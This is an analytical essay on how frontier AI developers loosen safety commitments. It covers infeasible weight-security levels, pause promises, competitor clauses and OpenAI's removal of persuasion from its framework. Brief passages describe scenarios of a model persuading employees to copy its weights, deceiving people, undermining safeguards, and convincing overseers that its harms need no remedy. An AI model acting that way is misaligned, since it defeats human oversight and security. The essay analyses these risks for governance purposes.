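Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can". In Yishai Cohen's version, if a person ought to do something at a certain time, then they can do it at that time. "Can" requires opportunity as well as ability, so a strong swimmer a hundred miles away has no duty to rescue a drowning child. Henne, Chituc and colleagues reject the principle in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’* (2016), but they list Kant, Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore among its supporters. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (2024) sets out one argument for the principle,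 which is that it explains why nobody can rationally deliberate about doing the impossible. Duties are supposed to guide choices, and a person has no choice to make about an impossible act.

Whether the principle helps a developer depends on what "cannot" means.

### Five meanings of "cannot"

Suppose a builder has promised a town a bridge and now says that the firm cannot deliver it.

| Meaning of "cannot" | What the builder might have in mind |
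|---|---|
| Physically impossible | No known material could span the river. |
| Impossible in the time available | The bridge would take three years, and the deadline is in one. |
| Impossible alone | The work needs a crane that only the army owns. |
| Possible only at ruinous cost | Finishing the bridge would bankrupt the firm. |
| Unwilling | The firm could finish the bridge but prefers a more profitable job. |

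If the bridge is physically impossible to build, the builder no longer has a duty to build it. A builder who is only short of time may still have to start now and finish late, and one who lacks a crane can ask the army for one.

Cost is a different kind of excuse from inability. *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* gives the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji's definition, under which a person ought to do something only if they have the opportunity, are physically and psychologically able to do it, and have some control over the outcome. The definition does not mention cost. The threat of bankruptcy may still excuse the builder, but only after someone has weighed it against what the town loses without a bridge.

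The political philosopher David Estlund argues that unwillingness is no excuse, even when it is deep-seated and predictable. On his account, people are able to do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, who write about political feasibility, separate hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints, such as the laws of nature, rule an outcome out, while soft constraints, such as economic and political conditions, make it less likely, and people can sometimes change them.

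### Whether Security Level 5 is impossible

Anthropic's example of an infeasible safeguard was the highest of five security levels for model weights. RAND (2024) defined each level by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
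| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND called SL5 "currently not possible", even though it had deliberately left out measures that needed novel research or might turn out to be infeasible. People still had to develop many of the required tools, which could take years, and a company would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about the top levels. Their views ranged from the claim that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the claim that no system could ever seriously hinder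 the most capable states. SL5 is impossible in the strict sense only if the second claim is true.

RAND's verdict no longer holds for running a finished model. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, describes SL5 facilities that organisations could build today with proven technology. These would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so SL5 has yet to be shown in a working facility.

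Training new models at SL5 is harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements, published in March for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the leading developers. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft requires each store of weights to stay in a single building and large transfers to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

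Cost is another obstacle. An essay from the think tank IFP estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars, and argues that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security and its competitors don't. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that companies would bear the cost while the benefits spread across society, and that some of the necessary powers belong only to the government.

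A company that trains frontier models cannot reach SL5 in the next year or so. Reaching it would be very expensive and would probably require government help. These are soft constraints, and companies and governments are already working on them.

Anthropic also used SL5 only as an illustration. Williams and Freund say the next security standard in its old policy was closer to SL4. RAND did not call SL4 impossible, though it warned that SL4 would require significantly more sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were still just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

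Holden Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed attackers within about two years, unless it paused development or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect was similar. On this account, the safeguards were incompatible with Anthropic's pace rather than impossible, and its promise had always allowed for such a conflict.

### Safeguards or a pause

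Anthropic promised either the higher safeguards or a pause, so it never promised the safeguards unconditionally. In logic, an either-or statement like this is called a disjunction. If S stands for the safeguards and P for the pause, Anthropic's duty was to bring about "S or P".

A person can comply with an either-or duty as long as one of the options is possible. Suppose a borrower has promised to return a book by Friday or pay for it, and the book burns in a fire. The borrower can no longer return it and so has to pay. It would be odd to say that the fire had cancelled the whole promise. The same reasoning applies to a developer:

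1. The developer must have the safeguards or pause.
2. It cannot have the safeguards.
3. It can pause.
4. So it must pause.

Under Anthropic's policy, infeasible safeguards alone lead to a pause. To justify dropping the whole commitment, the company has to show that pausing is also impossible, or that it would be wrong. From 2024 the policy also had a competitor clause, but that depended on what rivals did, not on whether the safeguards were feasible.

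Pausing is possible, since OpenAI stopped some of its frontier work for weeks in 2026. A company might reply that its investors would replace any leaders who paused for years. That could make a long pause impossible for those leaders, but the company made the promise, and its owners could choose to allow one.

Karnofsky also doubts that any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. He may be right, but on Estlund's view a prediction about what companies will do has no bearing on what they ought to do.

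### The case that pausing would be wrong

The best argument against the pause is that it could last long enough for a developer to fall behind its competitors. Anthropic declared its threshold for AI-assisted research met in November 2026. Based on the Task Force's target dates, a developer that stopped then and waited for SL5 would have paused for roughly one to three years, or longer if the work ran late, while leading developers are usually only months apart.

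A company that paused alone could still sell its existing models, but it might struggle to raise money for a secure facility. Anthropic argued when it rewrote the policy that such a company would also fall behind in safety research while less careful rivals carried on. Karnofsky adds that a proposal for everyone to stop competing is most credible when it comes from the leading company, so a company that drops out may lose influence over any law that would slow everyone down. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, but he has very little confidence that he could specify them in advance.

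If all this is correct, pausing would defeat the purpose of the commitment, which was to reduce risk. It can be right to break a promise for something more important, as when someone misses a lunch appointment to take an injured stranger to hospital. The argument therefore deserves a serious answer, but it is about consequences, and it depends on how much rivals would gain, how much the company's research is worth and how dangerous its next model would be. A critic can dispute each of these, but would have little to dispute if everyone agreed that pausing was impossible.

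Harm to the public is a strong reason to break a promise to pause, but lost sales are a weak one, because it was already clear in 2023 that pausing would be expensive. An argument against a three-year pause also does not rule out a six-month one, or training a model and running it only in a highly secure facility.

### When the inability is the company's own fault

"Ought implies can" seems to let people escape any duty by making themselves unable to perform it. Mapping Ignorance's *Kant, you can't* (2016) retells a case by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in which a man promises to drive a friend to the airport, then disables his own car because he doesn't feel like going. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the man still ought to drive his friend, even though he can't. In a 1984 paper, he proposed that in conversation "ought" only suggests "can". When we tell people they ought to do something,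 we usually assume they can, but that assumption is sometimes false.

Defenders of the principle, such as Peter Vranas in a 2007 paper, can reply that the man's duty ends when the car stops working, but that he did wrong earlier by disabling it. He is still to blame, and he may have new duties, such as apologising or paying for a taxi.

Vladimir Chituc and colleagues tested how ordinary people judge such cases in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (2016). There were almost 80 participants, according to Mapping Ignorance. In the first experiment, participants read two stories about Adams, who has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one story, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he doesn't want lunch and stays at home until 11:45, when it is too late to get there. Participants then rated, on a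 scale from −50 to 50, how much they agreed that at 11:45 Adams still ought to meet Brown at noon.

When the car had broken down, 68 percent disagreed. When Adams had stayed at home on purpose, 60 percent agreed, although he was equally unable to arrive in time. In a second experiment, people's judgements of what Adams ought to do correlated with how much they blamed him, but not significantly with whether they thought he could do it.

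In *Does ought imply can?* (2017), Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa asked 127 people about Walter, who has promised to collect a friend from the airport but is in hospital after a car crash. All but one said he no longer had to go. The study responded to *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, a 2015 study in which most people described Walter as obligated but unable. When Kurthy and colleagues put a follow-up question to 31 people who had described him that way, 23 said they did not mean he was still obligated after the crash.

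They did not test inability that people bring on themselves, and they accept that it may be an exception. But they suspect that Adams's odd behaviour confused some of Chituc's participants. They also reanalysed Chituc's third experiment, using only participants who agreed that the act was impossible, and found a correlation of 0.32 between judgements of duty and ability. The corresponding correlation in the second experiment was 0.07.

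These studies show how people use the word "ought", not what anyone owes. For a developer, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because neither Sinnott-Armstrong nor Vranas would excuse a person who causes their own inability. Sinnott-Armstrong would say that the person still has the original duty, and Vranas that they have already done wrong.

A developer can make itself unable to keep a commitment by starting too late. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot add secure buildings and specialised hardware at short notice. A company that needs them in 2028 but does nothing in 2026 can truthfully say in 2028 that it cannot comply. Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft standard, and the company has started its own ambitious security research. But it also chose a pace of development that Karnofsky considers incompatible with such strong protection. Its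 inability is therefore partly its own doing, though no company could have obtained tools that did not yet exist.

Someone can also be at fault for making a promise without checking that they can keep it. Anthropic had at least considered whether it could. It says it recognised from the beginning that some later safeguards "would likely be difficult or impossible for Anthropic to accomplish unilaterally", and hoped that governments would be helping by then. Karnofsky, who was promoting these policies in 2023, already thought that protecting model weights from states was unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon, but still found it useful to agree that such protection was desirable and work out the rest later.

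Given those doubts, promising the safeguards unconditionally would have been reckless, but promising either the safeguards or a pause was reasonable because Anthropic could always keep that promise by pausing. The pause was meant for the case where the safeguards proved infeasible. Anthropic can fairly say it isn't to blame for governments' slowness, but that explains only why it lacks the safeguards.

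### What infeasibility can justify

A developer that cannot deliver a safeguard may replace it, but should choose the strongest protection it can achieve against the same danger. If it cannot achieve SL5 for training, for example, it could commit to SL4 there and to SL5 wherever it runs the finished model. Anthropic replaced its promise of stronger security mainly with research goals, which may produce better protection later but do not commit it to any particular level now.

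The developer should also announce the problem as soon as it knows, because others may be able to help. If a government learns in 2026 that companies cannot secure their models alone, it still has time to fund a facility, but by 2028 it would be too late. Anthropic deserves credit for speaking up before it reached the higher levels, but it could have been plainer in 2023, when it already suspected that it would need help.

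Finally, the developer may owe a remedy. The one person in Kurthy's study who said Walter was still obligated explained that he should send notice and appoint someone to go in his place. Anthropic has given notice and says its Risk Reports will address any gaps between its security and what it recommends to the industry. A fuller remedy could include helping to pay for a secure facility that several developers share, or holding back the models that most need the missing protection until a replacement is working.

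## Loosening because rivals have not held back

A developer that could keep its promise to pause may still argue that pausing would achieve nothing if its rivals carry on. In 2023, METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones went as fast as they could, and it suggested that policies allow for this. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted competitor clauses, which let a developer lower its safeguards if rivals lack equivalent ones, but the two companies set very different conditions.

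### The argument from marginal risk

The usual argument for such a clause is based on marginal risk, the risk a developer adds to what already exists. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that developers compare their models with a baseline, such as a world in which an attacker has no AI model, and describes this as generally sensible. More recently, some developers have begun to include competitors' models in that baseline.

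Suppose a rival already sells a model that will explain how to make a nerve agent. A careful developer's filters prevent few attacks, because the attackers they block can go to the rival. The filters also annoy legitimate customers, some of whom leave. The careful developer then has less money for research, including safety research, and the careless rival may take the lead.

This argument is stronger for some risks than for others. An attacker needs only one unguarded model, so if five equally capable models are unguarded, guarding one achieves little. But each company could separately lose control of a model. If five developers each run an independent 1 percent risk of this, the chance of at least one such accident is 4.9 percent. If one developer stops taking that risk, the chance falls to 3.9 percent, or by about a fifth. That reduction isn't negligible, though the developer may still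 fear that a careless rival would take its place.

Outsiders can also find it hard to tell which baseline a developer is using. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline includes existing AI models. OpenAI uses both kinds. It compares a model with the tools available in 2021 to decide whether the model has reached its High threshold for biology, so rivals' models make no difference. But when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. A rival's carelessness can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking its competitor clause.

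### How the clauses differ

Anthropic rejected this use of marginal risk in its first policy. It left other companies' language models out of its baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote that the fact that those models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy's "extreme emergency" exception had a different rationale, which was that AI itself might help to stop a reckless rogue state.

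By October 2024 Anthropic had changed its mind. In a footnote to that month's edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival lacked them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions for using it. In the table, "scaling" means building more capable models.

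| Clause | When it applies | What the developer must do | How far safeguards may fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's model text, 2023 | Rivals' scaling creates unacceptable risk, and the developer has exhausted other ways to prevent it | Tell staff, the board and state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe, and keep working for limits on everyone | No limit stated |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency | Consult governments and make the case publicly as far as possible | No limit stated |
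| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival has passed, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate | No limit stated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and acknowledge it publicly | They must stay more protective than the rival's |

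METR's version would be the most painful to use, because a developer would have to announce that its own work was creating an immediate danger of catastrophe. METR also wanted the developer to answer for its decision to continue. These conditions should discourage casual use, but the developer must first be able to tell that the danger is immediate. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop METR's proposal, now thinks its text overestimated how clearly tests would reveal the risk, and he would tone that text down. A company with ambiguous test results could not honestly make the announcement, even if it could not show that its models were safe.

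OpenAI is the only one of these companies to set a minimum, which is that its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's. If the rival has no filters at all, a weak filter meets that minimum. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out the worst cases, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, its safeguards stayed in force unless it concluded that a rival was careless. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces that clause with promises to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are demonstrably careful. The old safeguards stayed in force even when Anthropic didn't know what its rivals were doing, but the new promises apply only if it has good evidence about them, which it expects it often won't have. Karnofsky thinks these promises signal intentions and do not robustly solve a coordination problem.

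Anthropic kept part of METR's idea in its reporting rules. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by citing marginal risk, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its reasoning. The report must also describe any benefits of continuing and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules remain in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

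### How small steps add up

Critics fear that competitor clauses will lower everyone's standards. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Max Tegmark, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute: "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told them that competitive pressure rather than safety governs the company's decisions. GovAI is more measured, but warns that increases in risk can accumulate and thinks nobody should accept these clauses as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion.

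The increases could accumulate. In a hypothetical case, five developers each regard a step as small if it raises the total risk of catastrophe by no more than 10 percent of its current level. The total starts at 1 percent, and the developers take turns invoking their clauses until each has done so four times. Every step multiplies the risk by 1.1, which is within the limit, but after 20 steps the total is 1 percent × 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 percent.

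Each developer could truthfully report that its own four steps, taken alone, would have raised the risk only from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. The test also allows larger increases as the risk grows. A 10 percent increase added 0.1 percentage points at the first step and 0.6 at the last.

The essay *marginal risk is bs* makes a similar point about the number of developers, and adds that a single developer can get past such a test by taking smaller steps. In the invented case, a developer that could not justify raising the total by 46 percent at once could raise it in four steps of 10 percent each.

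Measuring every step against the original 1 percent would help, but 20 steps of 0.1 points would still triple the risk. A limit on the total risk would work better. If each step raised the current risk by 10 percent and the developers agreed never to exceed 1.5 percent, they would have to stop after four steps, since the fifth would take the total to 1.6. But somebody would have to measure the total and decide who may use the remaining room, which no developer can do by itself.

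The case assumes that each loosening adds a new danger. If all five developers weaken the same filter, the later steps may add much less danger, because attackers could already get what they wanted after the first. The case also assumes that the clauses let developers keep loosening their commitments. Anthropic's 2024 clause might have allowed this, since each developer could respond to the last one's cut with a deeper cut of its own. OpenAI's clause would not, because a developer must keep its standards above those of the rival it cites, and the least careful of the five would have no rival to cite. If all five used OpenAI's clause, their standards could fall towards those of the least careful developer, but not below them. Marcus's criticism overlooks this protection, though it is weak if the least careful developer is very careless.

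A developer can also loosen its policy because a rival has loosened its own, even if no clause in the policy provides for this. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and worry that some will use its 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting the new reports and goals it introduced.

### Whether restraint is a coordination problem

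If every developer would prefer to slow down but none wants to be the only one, each could promise to hold back as long as the others do. Whether this works depends on what the rivals want.

| Type of rival | Would it rather race while others stop than stop with them? | Would it rather everyone stopped than everyone raced? | Effect of a conditional promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | No | Yes | Works once each side trusts the other |
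| Tempted | Yes | Yes | Works if cheating comes to light quickly |
| Determined | Yes | No | Fails, because the rival prefers the race |

Game theorists call a contest an assurance game if each player would rather hold back as long as the others do, and a prisoner's dilemma if each is tempted to go ahead even then. Anthropic described a collective action problem when it rewrote its policy, and Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real. But Karnofsky says he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem and strongly doubts that it is a prisoner's dilemma. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity, and that the pause would probably help them raise money and recruit staff.

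That is a good argument against pausing alone, but it does not rule out a conditional promise. A tempted rival would also take advantage of a lone pause but might accept a joint one. Karnofsky's broader conclusion depends on some rivals being determined rather than tempted. He may have reason to think they are, but he declines to name them, so outsiders can't check this. He accepts that the situation could change and says he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

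Determined rivals would need a government to restrain them, and even tempted rivals need a way to detect cheating. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have, and sometimes what their models can do, especially when the models are in training or used only by staff. Conditional promises would therefore need inspections or detailed reporting to be worth much.

### Proposals for shared limits

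Anthropic intends its recommendations to the industry to apply to all relevant developers. It would like outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether each case is good enough. Governments could do this through regulation, with similar standards of evidence in different countries so that developers don't all gravitate to the weakest. Until then, auditors or standards organisations could review the cases under voluntary schemes.

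A shared regime could also make safeguards cheaper. Anthropic would base security for its most capable models on the strongest likely attackers outside the regime, so participants would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. If a powerful state joined, developers might need less protection against it, which would be a reason to include it.

Dario Amodei has since proposed legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. OpenAI's 2025 framework is less ambitious. In it, the company promises to contribute to public policy, pandemic preparedness and cyberdefence, but these contributions are not limits that rivals could share. In September 2026, OpenAI called for documented safety arguments during training. This practice could become a shared limit if other developers adopted it and somebody outside the companies checked the arguments.

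Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic's own reasoning obliges it to push harder for regulation than it seemed to be doing, though they recognised that the political climate was difficult. A company that says it cannot act alone is more believable if it visibly works for rules that would bind it along with everyone else. METR made such work a condition of using its clause.

### Exceptions made in advance and conditions added later

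Suppose a builder promises to finish a house by June unless the timber yards go on strike. The buyer knows the risk and can arrange somewhere else to live. If the yards strike and the builder says so, the builder has kept to the agreement. It is different if the builder promises June without conditions, then announces in May that the date applies only if other builders are also on time. By then the buyer may have given up a flat.

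The developers' clauses fall between these two cases. Anthropic had an exception from the start, but the one it adopted in 2024 was much wider. Its list of that edition's notable changes mentions revised procedural commitments but not the wider exception. OpenAI's first framework barred the release of any model above medium risk, so its 2025 clause was also a later addition. But OpenAI announced the clause when it said none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks, so outsiders had a chance to object before the clause could affect a release.

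An exception made in advance also needs a trigger that outsiders can check, including which rival the developer means and what safeguards that rival lacks. If the developer can invoke the exception whenever it believes a rival is careless, outsiders know little more about what it will do than if it had promised nothing. OpenAI's promise to share information showing that its own safeguards remain stronger is a step towards making such checks possible.

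Anthropic could have kept its old policy and waited to see whether it needed the exception. Karnofsky says this would not obviously have been wrong, but he leans against it because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow. He also doubts that invoking the exception would have alarmed anyone, and fears other developers would have learned that they could drop inconvenient commitments without consequences. He may be right about the public reaction, but invoking the exception would have required Anthropic to point to a careless rival, which it did not have to do to rewrite the policy.

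## Moving a risk category into another policy

In the April 2025 revision that introduced its competitor clause, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework covers and said that other policies would deal with it. Whether this also loosened the commitment depends on what those policies require.

### What the 2023 framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and biological, nuclear and similar weapons. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could do the same work at almost no cost. It rated models by the kind of persuader they could match.

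| Level | Persuasive ability |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | An op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a typical person |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" who could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Enough to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests |

OpenAI used persuasion to illustrate its ban on releasing models that still rated above Medium after safeguards. In its example, a new model scores High in tests. OpenAI holds back the release until safeguards lower the risk to Medium, and it tightens security so that foreign disinformation groups can't steal the model. The board can overrule the company leaders' decision, and an outside auditor checks the result if OpenAI can find a qualified one.

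OpenAI also put tests of deception and social engineering in this category. One sample test was whether a model could talk employees into copying its weights to a new location.

According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, OpenAI's recent models had reached Medium on persuasion by April 2025. A model rated one level higher would have needed new safeguards before release.

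### The five criteria

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
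- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but did not say which ones it fails. OpenAI also left persuasion out of the new framework's research categories, which cover capabilities that fall short of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm.

Persuasion seems to meet the first criterion. OpenAI itself described in 2023 how a very persuasive model could sway elections or extract secrets. Such a model could also have deadlier uses, such as talking many people out of a vaccine during an epidemic.

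Persuasion less clearly meets the severity criterion, because OpenAI counts deaths, injuries and financial losses, and a manipulated election may directly cause none of them. But OpenAI tracked persuasion under its very similar 2023 definition of catastrophic risk, so a stricter definition of severity can't be the main reason for the change.

On the other three criteria, researchers have much better evidence than OpenAI had in April 2025.

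### What experiments have found since

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

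The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

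*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied something closer to ordinary use. The researchers had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks, they randomly divided the voters into three groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups kept the normal chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

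Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would shift the result by 1 percentage point, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. Its users also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. But Velez and colleagues had told the chatbot to be restrained, and a company that trained a model specifically to persuade might achieve more.

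### Persuasion against the remaining criteria

Developers can measure persuasive ability. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found differences between seven models that were consistent enough to rank Claude models as the most persuasive and Grok as the least. But OpenAI's criterion requires a test to track the potential for harm, and Velez and colleagues show that a conventional survey experiment can overstate persuasion in ordinary use about tenfold. Persuasion therefore only partly meets this criterion.

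AI that persuades people in conversation meets the net new criterion more clearly than AI that writes propaganda. A government could already hire thousands of people to write propaganda in 2021, but nobody could give every voter a private conversation with someone more persuasive than a debating champion. Chen and colleagues found that the AI models they tested outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

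The last criterion is the hardest to judge. Most of the effect on opinions faded within months, and corrections can sometimes reverse the rest. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could raise belief in a conspiracy theory, but that later corrections reversed the effect. This supports OpenAI's decision. However, if the harm is a manipulated election, fading opinions do not remedy it, because votes cast under a model's influence still count.

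So OpenAI can defend the exclusion under its own criteria, mainly by arguing that the harm is remediable or that political damage isn't severe as OpenAI defines the term. It couldn't make either argument about a model that reached the old Critical level.

### Protection before and after the move

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in several ways. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using OpenAI's products to manipulate political views. The company also restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigates misuse such as covert influence operations. It supports industry standards and state laws that help people see where digital content came from.

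| Protection | Under the 2023 framework | After April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Required, with and without safeguards | Not required, though OpenAI says it still studies persuasion |
| Threshold | Four levels | None |
| Required safeguard | Enough to bring a High model down to Medium before release | Rules on political use and investigations of misuse, with no condition for release |
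| Named decision-maker | OpenAI's leaders, with the board able to reverse them | None named for persuasion |
| Publication | Internal reports, and in practice findings with major releases | Reports on misuse, but no promised rating of each model |

Usage rules apply to users, whereas framework commitments restrict the developer. OpenAI can close a campaign's account for breaking its rules by using ChatGPT to target voters, but OpenAI would break no usage rule by releasing a model that can persuade almost anyone to do anything. The Model Spec restricts OpenAI somewhat more, because it describes how the company intends its models to behave, but it doesn't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must delay a release.

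Usage rules also do nothing about a model that deceives people without being told to. OpenAI partly covered this with two new research categories, neither of which has its own threshold. The one for models that undermine safeguards includes deception, and the one for long-range autonomy includes social engineering.

These other measures can still work. Costello and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. This refusal is a protection, but OpenAI could weaken it in a later model without missing any threshold.

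### The case for moving persuasion

Testing before release suits harms that can't be undone. Once a model has given someone working instructions for a nerve agent, closing the account achieves little. But an influence campaign needs many conversations over a long period, so a company has time to notice and stop it. Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, where outside auditors could detect it.

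A model's persuasiveness in tests may also be a poor guide to its actual influence. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that developers and campaigns may find it hard to turn the ability into real influence. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and says there is no evidence of such influence outside studies. On this view, OpenAI learns more by monitoring how people use its models than by rating each one in advance.

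A framework can also try to cover too much. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the company's framework is meant to focus on catastrophic risks and is "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". If senior staff spend less time on moderate risks, they have more time for severe ones.

### The case against

Zvi Mowshowitz thought including persuasion was one of the best things about the 2023 framework, partly because other developers had left it out. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepts part of OpenAI's reasoning. He agrees that being able to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out of the framework, and he thinks other teams and society at large should handle Medium-level persuasion.

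His objection concerns much more persuasive models. Remedying a harm requires people who recognise it and want to stop it, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them that there is no harm or no need to stop it. It could even convince them that it wasn't especially persuasive. He also thinks a preparedness framework exists to track dangers long before they arrive, so OpenAI should at least have kept persuasion as a research category.

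The experiments don't settle this, because nothing in them resembles Critical persuasion and the fading effects come from models far below that level. But they show that models improved enough to beat professionals within about a year of OpenAI's decision, which is a good reason to keep measuring.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so audiences may be a weak defence and much depends on the people who build the models. They add that the companies that control persuasive models could also influence public debate themselves, for example by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Rules for a company's users do not cover the company's own conduct.

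### Developers and regulators who kept the risk

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's revision, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, a risk closely related to persuasion, to its own framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that a model reaches the new threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company told Axios that it had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

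Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the threshold exploratory. If a model reaches it, Google DeepMind must make a safety case and find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public. Like OpenAI's defenders, the company says that such harm would be relatively slow and that society could defend itself. But it treats this only as a reason not to require very costly security for the model's weights, and it kept both the threshold and the review before release.

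The EU's code of practice also lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers must assess. Partly to comply with the code, OpenAI wrote a second document in 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It includes harmful manipulation, which it defines to cover influence operations and election interference. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

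This restored the category but few of the old protections. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation risk, and it prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. A general rule forbids it to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but without tiers outsiders can't tell how much manipulation risk would be unacceptable. OpenAI promises to show a board committee any material changes and to publish its reasons for them within 30 days.

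### Nuclear and radiological risks
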